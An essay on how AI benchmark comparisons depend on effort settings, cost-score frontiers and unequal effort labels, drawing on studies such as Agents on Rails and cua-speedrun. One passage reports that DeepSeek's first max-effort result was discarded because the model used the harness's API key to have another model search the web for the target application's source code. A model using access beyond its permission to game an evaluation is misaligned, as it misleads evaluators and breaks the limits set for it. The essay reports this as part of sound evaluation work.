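Google reported the best of three runs for Gemini 4 Argon, while Anthropic reported the average of five for Opus 5. With the same two-point standard deviation as before, taking the best of three would add about 1.7 points on average, more than the 1.4 points between the two models. Opus 5 scored 68.3% when Snorkel ran it at maximum effort, which is below the score Google reported for Gemini. These figures may all be honest estimates of what each model can do under favourable conditions, but they are a poor basis for ranking models a few points apart.

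### Objections to using the highest setting

The obvious objection to testing models at their highest setting is cost. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to achieve its leading score on one index. Few people would pay that for routine work. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, calculates that a human expert would carry out the simulated 32-step network attack in AISI's test more cheaply, quickly and reliably than Claude Mythos.

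This objection is convincing for someone choosing a model to buy, but less so for safety tests, because a criminal may not be able to hire a willing expert and can run copies of an agent against many targets at once. Cost still affects how urgent the danger is, since far more people can afford a $60 attack than a $6 million one. A tester who finds a dangerous ability at a very high budget should therefore report the cost along with the result.

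A second difficulty is that the vendor decides what "highest" means. Two models at max may use very different amounts of computation, and a vendor can add a new level above the old maximum. Evaluators can partly avoid this by raising the token budget themselves until the score levels off. But a larger budget has no effect on a model that stops on its own after 200,000 tokens. To find out whether it could do better, the evaluator would have to tell it to keep checking or start new attempts, and the test would then also measure the effect of those instructions.

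Modes that run several agents at once make it unclear what counts as one model. GPT-5.6 Sol has a multi-agent mode called "ultra", but Steel.dev notes that OpenAI reported OSWorld 2.0 results only for Sol working as a single agent. If "highest setting" includes ultra, the published score wasn't measured at Sol's highest setting, but excluding ultra leaves out a mode that customers can use. A multi-agent system can divide a job among copies of a model, or have several copies attempt it and choose one answer. The result may count as a single attempt even though it used as much computation as several ordinary runs.

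It makes sense to include multi-agent modes in a safety test, since an attacker with API access could build something similar. In a comparison between models, the evaluator should list the multi-agent system separately and count the tokens all its agents use. Its advantage will also depend on the tasks. METR's time-horizon tasks are supposed to be hard to split up, such as debugging a system where each fix reveals another fault. Extra agents would probably help less on these tasks than on a job made of many independent parts.

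## The case for comparing models at equal cost

A score at the highest setting shows what a model can do when cost hardly matters. Some evaluators consider this score incomplete because spending more on computation raises almost any agent's score. They compare models at equal cost, or plot scores against costs so readers can make the comparison themselves.

### Simple methods that matched elaborate agents

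The argument for comparing agents at equal cost goes back to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024). If a test can identify a correct answer, an agent can keep trying until it passes, so its accuracy rises with the number of attempts. The accuracy of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, rose from nearly 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries and to over 30% with a million. A leaderboard that leaves out cost therefore favours whoever spends the most. A higher effort setting also raises accuracy at greater cost, but within a single attempt.

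Kapoor and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with example tests. They reran three published agents. LATS searches through alternative versions of the code, Reflexion has the model explain why its last answer failed before it tries again, and LDB debugs the code as it runs. They compared these agents with much simpler methods. "Warming" calls the same model up to five times, with a little more randomness in the later attempts, and stops when the code passes the example tests. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

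| Method | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB (GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |

Warming scored within 0.1 points of the best agent at 39% of the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored lower than a single attempt by GPT-4. The papers that introduced these agents had not reported cost as a main result, so readers couldn't tell whether the gains came from the agents' design or from extra calls to the model.

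Retrying is unusually well suited to HumanEval because its problems are short and include tests. Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning and reflection may help more on harder programming work. Their experiment shows that accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which elaborate harnesses help, not that such harnesses are useless on long tasks.

Not every evaluation needs dollar costs. A researcher studying a new training method can do better by holding computation constant, because prices change and large providers can charge less. Someone choosing a product needs to know what it will cost for the way they will use it. NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, gives the model a whole book and asks all the questions about it at once. GPT-4 cost $99.80 to run that way, while a version that looked up relevant passages cost $52.80, and the two were almost equally accurate. But readers usually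 ask one question at a time, and sending the whole novel with each question would have cost about $2,590.

### How to read a Pareto frontier

Kapoor and colleagues, several of whom went on to build the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, propose plotting each agent's accuracy against its cost. Configuration A dominates configuration B if A costs no more, scores no less, and is better on at least one of the two measures. The Pareto frontier is the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates. In the table above, Reflexion and LATS are off the frontier because one attempt by GPT-4 was cheaper and more accurate than either.

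A reader who knows each option's cost and score can find the highest score within a budget or the lowest cost for a target score. With $2 to spend on the HumanEval problems, the best option is one attempt by GPT-4, which scores 89.6%. The cheapest option that scores at least 90% is the mixed version of LDB, at $2.19.

A buyer with many tasks can also split them between two configurations. Sending a random 76% of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation would cost $1.93 in total and solve an expected 91.2% of them. One GPT-4 attempt at each problem costs the same but solves 89.6%. Kapoor and colleagues therefore draw their frontier as a convex curve and leave the single GPT-4 attempt off it.

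### Combining score and cost in one number

A plot doesn't produce a ranking, and some researchers want one. Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Effi*, calculate the area under a curve. For each spending level b, let R(b) be the share of issues that the agent solves for b or less. With a cap of B, the score is

E = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ R(b) db.

Under a cap of $1, an issue solved for 20 cents counts as 0.8 of a success, and one solved for 90 cents counts as 0.1. Fan and colleagues use caps of $1, two million tokens, and 30 minutes on each of two time measures.

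One study tested five harnesses with three small or mid-sized models on 50 issues from real code repositories. The harness Agentless, running the model Qwen3-32B, solved the most issues, 48%, and had the best scores for tokens and money. AutoCodeRover, running the same model, solved 38% but came first on both measures of time. Agentless writes many candidate fixes and tests them all, which uses few tokens but takes a long time. Which agent is most efficient therefore depends on which resource is scarce.

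The choice of cap can also change the ranking. Suppose agent A solves 40% of issues at 10 cents each and agent B solves 50% at 50 cents each. A scores higher with a $1 cap (36% to 25%), but B scores higher with a $10 cap (47.5% to 39.6%). Choosing a cap is in effect deciding how much a solved issue is worth.

This formula also leaves out the money spent on failed attempts, since R(b) counts only solved issues. That spending can be large. When the harness SWE-agent ran GPT-4o mini, failed attempts used 8.9 million tokens on average, compared with 1.9 million for successful ones. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to agents that keep repeating themselves until they reach a limit. Some of it may be because the unsolved issues were harder, but the customer pays for failed attempts whatever the cause.

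Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, include failures by dividing the expected cost of an attempt, C, by the probability that it succeeds, R:

v = C / R.

If attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/R attempts on average, so v is the expected cost of one correct answer. It is infinite when the model can't solve the problem. For a whole benchmark, dividing C by R gives the cost per solved task, while C alone is the cost per task.

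Cost per attempt and cost per solved task can rank models differently. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, 1,000 attempts cost about $0.56 with GPT-4o mini and $1.10 with Llama-3.3-70B. But GPT-4o mini got only 14.6% of its answers right, against 33.3% for Llama, so 1,000 correct answers cost about $3.84 with GPT-4o mini and $3.30 with Llama. A model that costs more per attempt costs less per solved task whenever its success rate is higher by a larger factor than its price.

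Cost per solved task also has a weakness, because a cheap model can do well on it by solving only the easy tasks. Llama-3.1-8B got 12.5% of the AIME answers right, at about 0.2 cents per correct answer. OpenAI's o3-mini got 77.1% right, at more than ten times that cost per correct answer. But a customer who needs every problem solved can't just run the Llama model repeatedly, because it almost never solves the hard ones.

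Erol and colleagues deal with this by calculating v separately for each problem and adding a human expert as a fallback. If the model's cost per correct answer exceeds the expert's fee, which they put at $20 for an AIME problem, the customer pays the expert. The average cost per problem is then $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B and $2.03 with o3-mini. The order reverses because the expert solves about three-quarters of the problems with Llama-3.1-8B and about a tenth with o3-mini. The calculation assumes that the expert is always right and that the customer can recognise a wrong answer for free. The second assumption is often untrue of an agent's overnight work.

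Managing spending can also be part of the task. In *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) give agents a fixed pool of credits and charge them for tokens, local tests and elapsed time. The leading models they tried had trouble balancing these costs.

### A test of 56 desktop configurations

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of cost and score for desktop agents. It tests 56 configurations on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in programs such as browsers and spreadsheets, and 21 on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0. A configuration is a model with a particular effort setting and harness. The paper reports each configuration's average partial score, time and model cost per task, counting failed attempts.

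Run times on desktop tests are hard to compare because laboratories use different machines. Aggarwal and colleagues used the same virtual machine setup for every agent, started the clock when the agent received its instructions, and excluded setup and grading time. Before the main runs, they sent known clicks and keystrokes to check that they arrived correctly. In one existing harness, an instruction to scroll down five notches had scrolled up by 600.

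They also reduced the number of tasks, to 50 of 295 on OSWorld and 52 of 63 on OSWorld 2.0. They described each task by the scores that several earlier agents had achieved on it, so that two tasks are close together if the same agents did well or badly on both. They then looked for the subset with the smallest value of

E = (2A − B − C) / D,

where A is the average distance between the chosen tasks and all tasks, B the average distance among the chosen tasks, C the average among all tasks, and D a scaling factor. A low value means that the subset has about the same mix of tasks as the full benchmark.

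The method was tested by choosing tasks without one agent's results, then comparing that agent's score on the subset with its score on the full set. On OSWorld, the average error was 2.2 points with 50 tasks but over four points with 49 or 51, so the lower figure may be partly luck. On OSWorld 2.0, the error was 1.3 points, which is less surprising because the subset contains most of the benchmark.

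On OSWorld, four configurations make up the cost frontier. GPT-5.6 Luna, called directly through the API, scored 61.8% at low effort for about one cent per task, 75.6% at medium for two cents and 81.6% at high for three cents. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort scored 91.6% for 11 cents. GPT-6 Astra at xhigh reached the same score in the same time, about 127 seconds, but cost 71 cents. The time frontier includes Claude Opus 5 at low effort, which scored 87.6% in 86 seconds, and Astra at low effort, which scored 90.8% in 90 seconds. No open-weight model was on either frontier. Kimi K3 at max scored 89.6%, the same as Astra at high, but took 4.4 times as long.

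**OSWorld 2.0.** The longer tasks separate the models much more clearly. These are the configurations on the cost frontier:

| Configuration | Partial score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3, minimal | 34.0% | $0.39 | 25 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 35.3% | $1.88 | 23 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 59.9% | $2.91 | 34 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 60.2% | $5.02 | 51 minutes |
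| GPT-6 Astra, low | 68.2% | $6.34 | 15 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 75.0% | $7.39 | 15 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra, xhigh | 76.9% | $8.18 | 21 minutes |

With $3 per task, the best choice is Gemini at medium effort. With $6, it is Gemini at high, although the last $2.10 of its cost adds only 0.3 points. A buyer who could spend an average of $5.02 per task would do better to send 47% of the tasks to Astra at high effort and the rest to Gemini at medium, for an expected score of 67.0%. For a score of at least 70%, the cheapest choice is Astra at high. If time matters more than money, the best choice is always Astra, because its configurations make up the entire time frontier.

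A configuration includes the harness, which can greatly change a model's position on these plots. At low effort, Luna scored 61.8% through the API and 75.6% in OpenAI's Codex, which took twice as long and cost more than twice as much. At medium and high effort, the direct API was more accurate, faster and cheaper than Codex. Aggarwal and colleagues ran each model in its public reference agent or through its own computer-use interface, so their frontier compares whole systems rather than models alone.

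Batching, in which an agent issues several actions before it looks at the screen again, also changed the results. When Astra had to take a new screenshot after every action, its score at xhigh effort stayed at 91.6%, but its time per task on OSWorld rose from 127 to 183 seconds. Allowing Kimi K3 to make several tool calls at once raised its score at max effort from 85.6% to 89.6% and cut its time from 606 to 444 seconds, but at high effort it made Kimi slower and slightly less accurate.

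Astra at low effort became slower and more expensive on a faster desktop. When the researchers cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from over two seconds to a few hundredths of a second or less, its time per task rose from 90 to 99 seconds and its cost from 53 to 91 cents. Screenshots sometimes arrived before the program had responded. In one run, the first screenshot didn't show the "Save As" window, so the agent waited and asked for another.

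### When higher effort costs less

It is natural to expect a higher effort setting to buy a better score with more time and money. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older model, did not follow that pattern on OSWorld:

| Effort | Partial score | Time per task | Cost per task | Model calls | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33.6% | 492 seconds | $1.40 | 56 | 1,598 |
| Medium | 57.6% | 268 seconds | $0.59 | 33 | 4,125 |
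| High | 59.6% | 337 seconds | $0.81 | 38 | 5,167 |

At low effort, the model generated the fewest tokens but wasted many steps. For example, it repeatedly tried to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations instead of typing it. At medium effort, it reasoned more before each action and needed 23 fewer calls, which saved more money than the extra reasoning cost. Medium effort therefore dominates low effort here, and choosing low effort would not save money.

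Some other models showed a smaller version of the same effect on OSWorld. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from medium to xhigh effort, its score rose from 79.6% to 81.6%, while its time fell from 121 to 108 seconds and its cost from 54 to 53 cents. Yutori n2 also did better at xhigh than at low, in less time and for less money. But for Gemini 3.8 Flash, going from low to medium doubled the cost and left the score at 91.6%, and high effort lowered the score to 87.6%. For Astra on CUA-World, a benchmark of long tasks in specialised software, going from high to xhigh, the highest setting, raised the cost from $11.11 to $15.06 and lowered the score from 94.2% to 93.0%.

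### How one setting changes the gap between two models

The OSWorld 2.0 results show how much a comparison can depend on a single choice. Suppose an evaluator runs Astra at high effort and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low. Astra scores 75.0% and Gemini 35.3%, a gap of 39.7 points. If the evaluator changes only Gemini's setting, to medium, Gemini scores 59.9% and the gap shrinks to 15.1 points. Choosing the same label for both models doesn't settle the matter:

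| Settings | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra high, Gemini low | 75.0% | 35.3% | 39.7 points |
| Both low | 68.2% | 35.3% | 32.9 points |
| Astra high, Gemini medium | 75.0% | 59.9% | 15.1 points |
| Both high | 75.0% | 60.2% | 14.8 points |
| Both medium | 67.2% | 59.9% | 7.3 points |

Astra leads in every row, which is good evidence that it is the more capable system on these tasks. But the size of its lead varies by a factor of more than five, and a buyer needs to know that size to decide whether Astra is worth its price. Astra at high effort costs $5.52 more per task than Gemini at low effort, or 14 cents per extra point. It costs $4.48 more than Gemini at medium effort, or 30 cents per extra point. A buyer who saw only the first comparison would underestimate the price of the extra quality by about half.

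These two models can't be compared at exactly equal cost with the settings tested. Gemini's most expensive setting, high effort, cost $5.02 per task, and Astra's cheapest, low effort, cost $6.34. Astra scored 8.0 points more in that comparison, for another $1.32. Two attempts by Gemini at medium effort would bring the costs closer, at $5.83, but the user would need a reliable way to pick the better result.

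These are partial scores, so dividing cost by score doesn't give the cost per solved task.

### What a spending limit can hide

A comparison at equal cost can hide how well a model performs on a larger budget. If an evaluator had considered only configurations that averaged $3 or less on OSWorld 2.0, Astra would not have appeared, and the best result would have been Gemini's 59.9%. A safety tester who relied on that figure would have missed a score 17 points higher that anyone could get for another $5.26 per task.

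Supporters of cost comparisons can answer that the evaluator should publish the whole frontier instead of one point on it. A buyer can then read the plot at their budget, and a safety tester can look at the expensive end. If the evaluator also marks each model's default setting, the plot is useful to people who never change it. This seems right to me only if the evaluator has tested enough settings, and evaluators often haven't.

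Claude Opus 5 ran only at low effort on OSWorld 2.0, where it scored 52.1% for $10.01, well short of the frontier. Snorkel AI separately ran Opus 5 at maximum effort, and it scored 68.3%. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the task sets and harnesses differed, but the low-effort result is poor evidence of what Opus 5 can do.

Plotting only the frontier also leaves out every dominated configuration, including settings a reader may already be using. Aggarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by listing all their results. Even their most expensive point gives only a lower bound on Astra's best score, because the score was still rising slightly between the high and xhigh effort settings.

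Full curves are expensive to produce. At the average costs Aggarwal and colleagues report, running the 19 configurations with known costs once through the 52 OSWorld 2.0 tasks would cost about $3,800. An evaluator who can afford only one setting per model still has to choose which one, and that choice can change a score by almost 25 points, as the Gemini results show.

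## Whether the same effort label means the same thing across models

An evaluator who can test only one setting per model could give every model the same effort label. This would be a fair test if "medium" or "max" meant the same thing for every model. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which tests whether models can identify a word's meaning in a sentence, treats the labels as comparable. It lists seven models' scores by effort level and warns that comparisons are valid only between models at the same level.

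Providers offer different effort levels. In that test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had four levels, from low to xhigh, Gemini 3.1 Pro had nothing above high, and most models had a single setting. Rankings therefore tend to mix labels. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks 69 models from about a million sessions, Claude models at max held the top three places on 22 November, and Gemini 4 Neon at xhigh held the fourth. Even when two models are both set to max, an evaluator can't tell from the labels alone whether they are doing comparable amounts of work.

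### Eleven models on 20 Rails tickets

Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin collected some of the most direct evidence on this in September 2026, when they repeated the second stage of *Agents on Rails* at higher effort. The agents had to build 20 features in Fizzy, an existing Rails application, each from a written ticket. Every model attempted each ticket three times at its default effort, for a total of 60 runs, and nine of the models made another 60 runs at the highest effort the team could set. The costs per solved run in the table below include the cost of failed runs.

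| Model | Effort | Success | Cost of 60 runs | Minutes per run | Cost per solved run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium to max | 35% to 53% | $150 to $398 | 9 to 24 | $7.14 to $12.44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | High to max | 32% to 32% | $548 to $1,146 | 23 to 45 | $28.84 to $60.32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | High to max | 25% to 32% | $591 to $902 | 24 to 33 | $39.40 to $47.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium to max | 18% to 28% | $45 to $221 | 11 to 30 | $4.09 to $13.00 |
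| GPT-5.6 Luna | Medium to max | 0% to 27% | $1.69 to $29 | 3 to 19 | None solved, then $1.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium to high | 28% to 23% | $175 to $191 | 27 to 25 | $10.29 to $13.64 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Medium to max | 10% to 20% | $158 to $782 | 12 to 20 | $26.33 to $65.17 |
| Grok 4.6 | High to xhigh | 15% to 17% | $254 to $395 | 17 to 24 | $28.22 to $39.50 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | High to max | 12% to 17% | $23 to $33 | 27 to 39 | $3.29 to $3.30 |

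The other two models, GLM 5.3 Flash (15%) and Kimi K3 (13%), run at max by default, so the team had no higher setting to try.

The team threw out DeepSeek's first result at max, 37%, because the model had used the harness's API key to get another model to search the web for Fizzy's source code. It also regraded every run from this stage because its harness had been restoring the application's original test files before grading. An agent that changed the tests along with the feature, as developers normally do, could therefore score zero for finished work. The figures in the table come from the post that announced the regrading, so they presumably use the new grades. The team's first report on this stage, published on 9 September, came before the regrading.

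At the defaults, Astra solved two more runs than Fable 5.1, 21 against 19. At the top settings it solved 13 more. Someone who saw only the first result would call the models about equal, and someone who saw only the second would call Astra much better. The full rankings also differ:

| Place | At default effort | At the highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra, 35% | GPT-6 Astra, 53% |
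| 2 | Claude Fable 5.1, 32% | Claude Fable 5.1, 32% (tied) |
| 3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 28% | Claude Opus 5, 32% (tied) |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5, 25% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 28% |
| 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 18% | GPT-5.6 Luna, 27% |
| 6 | Grok 4.6, 15% (tied) | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 23% |
| 7 | GLM 5.3 Flash, 15% (tied) | Muse Spark 1.3, 20% |
| 8 | Kimi K3, 13% | Grok 4.6, 17% (tied) |
| 9 | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, 12% | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, 17% (tied) |
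| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3, 10% | GLM 5.3 Flash, 15% |
| 11 | GPT-5.6 Luna, 0% | Kimi K3, 13% |

Of the 55 pairs of models, 14 swap places between the two columns, though some of those swaps depend on only a few runs and may be due to chance. Luna rises from last place to fifth. GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 each drop three places even though their results don't change, because they were already at max in the first column, where several of the other models were at medium.

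Matching the labels wouldn't have made the work equal. Five of the models ran at medium, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 28%, and Luna, which scored 0%. Gemini's runs took 27 minutes each and cost $175 in total, while Luna's took three minutes each and cost $1.69 in total. Token prices explain part of the hundredfold difference in cost, and server speed may explain part of the difference in time. Even so, the two models probably did different amounts of work at "medium".

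### How much reasoning the top setting added

The team also compared the number of reasoning tokens per step at the top setting and at the default. At the top setting, OpenAI's models used roughly 3 to 8 times as many, Claude Opus about 60% more, Grok 25% more and Gemini 3% more. The team concludes that "max" means different things across providers.

The conclusion is probably right, but these percentages exaggerate the difference because the models started from different levels. On the usual scale of low, medium, high, xhigh and max, OpenAI's models went up three levels, Claude Opus two, and Grok and Gemini one each. The average increase per level is 44–100% for OpenAI, 26% for Claude Opus, 25% for Grok and 3% for Gemini. By this measure, Claude Opus and Grok are similar, OpenAI's levels remain further apart, and Gemini's top two levels are almost the same.

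A ratio also doesn't show the starting amount. A model that reasons at length by default will show a small percentage increase even if it still reasons more than other models at max. To tell whether two models do the same amount of work at max, an evaluator needs the number of tokens each one used.

Raising the effort setting changes the number of steps a model takes as well as how much it reasons at each one. At its default setting, Luna took 19 steps per run, and the team describes it as guessing. At max, it took 90 steps and ran the test suite five times as often. If its reasoning per step increased by the factor of 3 to 8 that the team gives for OpenAI's models, its total reasoning per run increased by a factor of roughly 14 to 38, while its bill increased by a factor of 17.

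Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved almost the same at high effort as at medium. On 16 of the 20 tickets it failed at the same points, and the three runs it lost at high were on tickets it had solved in only two of three attempts at medium. Its drop from 28% to 23% is therefore poor evidence that high effort harms its performance. More likely, medium and high are nearly the same setting for this model, which would fit its almost identical scores at the two settings on OSWorld 2.0, the desktop results in the previous section.

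Fable 5.1's cost and running time, by contrast, about doubled at max. It clearly did more work, yet it failed the same tickets on the same checks. Two of its runs reached the 90-minute limit, and three of Muse Spark's reached a $60 spending limit, so the top scores for those two models might have been slightly higher without the limits.

### Unequal steps between levels

The Rails experiment tested at most two effort levels per model. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three levels on two older models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models used the same harness and tools on 161 office-style tasks, such as scheduling, finding data and coordinating several services. The score is the share of tasks that a model passed on all three attempts, which is stricter than the success rate in the Rails table.

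| Effort | GPT-5.4 score | Gemini 3.1 Pro score | Gap | GPT-5.4 output tokens | Gemini output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.8% | 32.3% | 25.5 points | 2,381 | 1,659 |
| Medium | 61.5% | 34.2% | 27.3 points | 3,631 | 2,014 |
| High | 60.2% | 55.9% | 4.3 points | 5,518 | 4,342 |

The gap between the models is about six times as large at low effort as at high effort, even though all three rows compare them at the same label. Gemini's score rose 23.6 points from low to high effort, while GPT-5.4's three scores differed by at most 3.7 points.

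The token counts help explain this. GPT-5.4 used about 52% more output tokens at each level than at the level below. Gemini used only 21% more at medium than at low, but 116% more at high than at medium. Its tool calls rose similarly, from 5.9 per run to 6.2 and then 11.6. An evaluator who chose "medium" as a neutral midpoint would therefore have tested GPT-5.4 halfway up its range and Gemini near the bottom of its own.

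GPT-5.4 scores higher than Gemini whichever effort settings are compared, because even its score at low effort is 1.9 points above Gemini's at high effort. But Gemini's rank among the other models depends on its effort setting. At high effort, it came fifth of the seven models for which Ye and colleagues also give costs. At low or medium effort, it would have come last, behind DeepSeek V3.2 at 42.2%, if the others had stayed at their highest settings.

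The two experiments also suggest that the same effort label means different things across Google's models. Raising effort from medium to high more than doubled Gemini 3.1 Pro's output on these tasks but added only 3% to Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning per step on the Rails tickets. The comparison is rough because the tasks and measures differ, but the difference is large.

### The same label on a newer version

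Developers can change what an effort level does when they release a new model. *Opus 4.8's "Low" Effort Now Outscores the Old "Max" on Coding Benchmarks*, an article on an AI news site, reports that Opus 4.8 at low effort beat previous Claude models at max effort on SWE-Bench Pro. It cites Anthropic's system card, the document on testing and risks that accompanies a new model.

The article is weak evidence because it gives no scores and doesn't name the earlier models. It also describes a new level above max, whereas Anthropic's scale has xhigh between high and max. It would be safer to look for the scores in the system card before relying on the claim.

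A better model can score higher at low effort than its predecessor did, without using more tokens. So even if the claim is correct, it doesn't prove the article's assumption that Anthropic moved the scale. Hallie's report that Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on about the same number of tokens suggests that the model improved instead. If correct, the claim would show that readers can't infer much about quality from an effort label unless they know the model version. A script that still requests max because an older model needed it may be wasting money.

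Token counts from OpenAI's models are better evidence that the amount of work behind a label changes from model to model. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compared Astra with its predecessor, Sol, in the same harness, Codex. At max, Astra used about a third as many tokens as Sol. The two cost about the same because Astra's prices are 2.5 times Sol's, and Astra scored two points higher on the company's index of coding-agent tests.

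The Rails results show a less simple change. Astra's token prices are all 2.5 times Sol's, so if the team paid list price for both, dividing Astra's bill by 2.5 gives what its tokens would have cost at Sol's prices. That comes to $60 at medium effort, a third more than Sol's $45, and $159 at max, 28% less than Sol's $221. Weighted by price, Astra used more tokens than Sol on these tickets at medium and fewer at max, so no single conversion factor would translate one model's effort labels into the other's.

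### Effort as one term of a contract

Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, argues that access to a model is a contract with several terms. These include the model requested, the model that actually answers, the effort setting or lack of one, the output limit, the prompt, the price list and the date. On this view, the meaning of "high" depends on the exact model, so a single rule for all of a provider's models is too coarse.

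In July 2026, Moon compared the official documentation for seven models with their responses to test requests. When a request left out the effort level, the responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna all gave it as medium. Anthropic's documentation lists high as the default for Claude Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. But reasoning is always on in Fable 5, adjusted by the model itself in Sonnet 5, and off in Opus 4.8 unless the request turns it on. Claude Haiku 4.5 has no effort setting.

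The test requests confirmed only some of this. Fable 5 returned an error when Moon tried to switch off its reasoning. Opus 4.8 produced no reasoning, as documented, but the question was so easy that a model might have produced none even with reasoning available.

This could affect comparisons that look well matched. In the first stage of *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov ran every model at its default effort setting, which is labelled "high" for both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5 solved 57 of 63 runs, and Opus 4.8 solved 50. If the requests also left the reasoning mode unset, and the documentation is right, only one of the two models was reasoning before it acted.

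Moon's main experiment compared two ways of requesting high effort from Sonnet 5. One set effort to high explicitly, and the other omitted the setting, which defaults to high according to Anthropic's documentation. Moon ran each version five times on each of 30 problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics contest. The explicit request cost an average of 8.0 cents per call and the default request 7.0 cents, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.2 to 2.0 cents. Accuracy was 92.7% with the explicit setting and 91.3% without it, too close to tell apart.

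That difference isn't enough to refute Anthropic's statement that explicitly requesting the default changes nothing. The median costs were nearly equal, at 4.2 and 4.1 cents, so the difference comes largely from the more expensive calls. The explicit request also always entered the queue before the request it was paired with, and Moon points out that request order or server conditions could have affected the result.

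On one mathematics problem, five identical high-effort requests to the same model cost between 0.06 cents and 39 cents, a 600-fold range. The cheapest calls gave wrong answers, and a single expensive one gave the right answer. These were single replies, not agent runs, but they show that a label doesn't fix the amount of computation even for one model and one question. Evaluators have to average over many runs before they can say how much work an effort level involves.

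### Publishing the scale or measuring the tokens

Developers could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing, for each model, whether the effort level changes reasoning, tool use or both, whether reasoning is on by default, and how many tokens the model typically uses at each level on a public set of tasks. They could do this without revealing how they train these settings, which they now disclose only in part. They could also post a dated notice whenever they retune a level, so that evaluators know when old scores no longer apply.

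Publishing details of effort settings would help evaluators pick comparable levels, but it wouldn't make the labels equivalent, so evaluators would still need to treat each model separately. *GPT 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting*, a post by Toloka, which sells AI data and evaluations, gives the same advice because Toloka found that xhigh effort helped GPT-5.6 Terra but not Sol, a model from the same release.

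Without waiting for developers, testers can run each model at several effort levels, record the tokens it uses, and compare scores at equal token use. In the Claw-Eval figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 4,342 output tokens at high effort, between the amounts GPT-5.4 used at medium and high. A straight line between GPT-5.4's scores at those two levels gives it about 61.0% at that token count, 5.1 points ahead of Gemini. At 2,381 tokens, the amount GPT-5.4 used at low effort, the same method gives Gemini about 37.6%, 20.2 points behind GPT-5.4.

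The gap still depends on the budget, but the reader now knows the budget. The second estimate is much less reliable than the first, because Gemini has no setting between 2,014 and 4,342 tokens and its score may not rise in a straight line between them. It is safer to report Gemini's scores at those two settings.

Token counts aren't perfectly comparable either, because providers divide text into tokens differently and a large model does more computation per token than a small one. Output token counts also exclude the context that the model rereads on every call. At high effort, GPT-5.4's context peaked at 49,000 tokens and Gemini's at 32,000, so one of two agents with equal output could still process far more text. Evaluators can account for this by recording input and output tokens separately.

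Ruby on Rails' page *Rails is built for AI*, which carries the current *Agents on Rails* leaderboard, already lists each model's effort level and compares configurations by token use, cost and speed as well as accuracy. Its accuracy figures now include partial credit for optional checks, so readers can't compare them directly with the September percentages.

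## Whether more effort solves more tasks

Unequal labels would matter less if every model did its best at its highest setting, because an evaluator could then run each model at that setting and treat the score as the model's limit. This approach assumes that extra effort rarely turns a success into a failure. Sun and colleagues tested that assumption on eight models in October 2026, changing the effort setting while keeping each model's tasks, prompts and harness the same.

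Four of the models are proprietary (GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and Claude Sonnet 5) and four have open weights (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash). They answered 30 problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics contest and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, each in a single reply. They also attempted 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 from SWE-Bench Pro as agents, with the SWE-Bench Pro tasks split evenly across its 11 repositories. The team found max effort too expensive for the proprietary models, so their highest setting was xhigh.

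### Tasks gained and lost

In single replies, extra effort almost always helped. On AIME, seven of the eight models scored higher at their highest setting than at the lowest one that uses reasoning, and Sonnet 5 rose from 72.3% to 97.3%. The exception, DeepSeek V4 Flash, slipped from 96.3% to 95.3%. The Terminal-Bench results were less regular:

| Model | Low | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|
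| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.2% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
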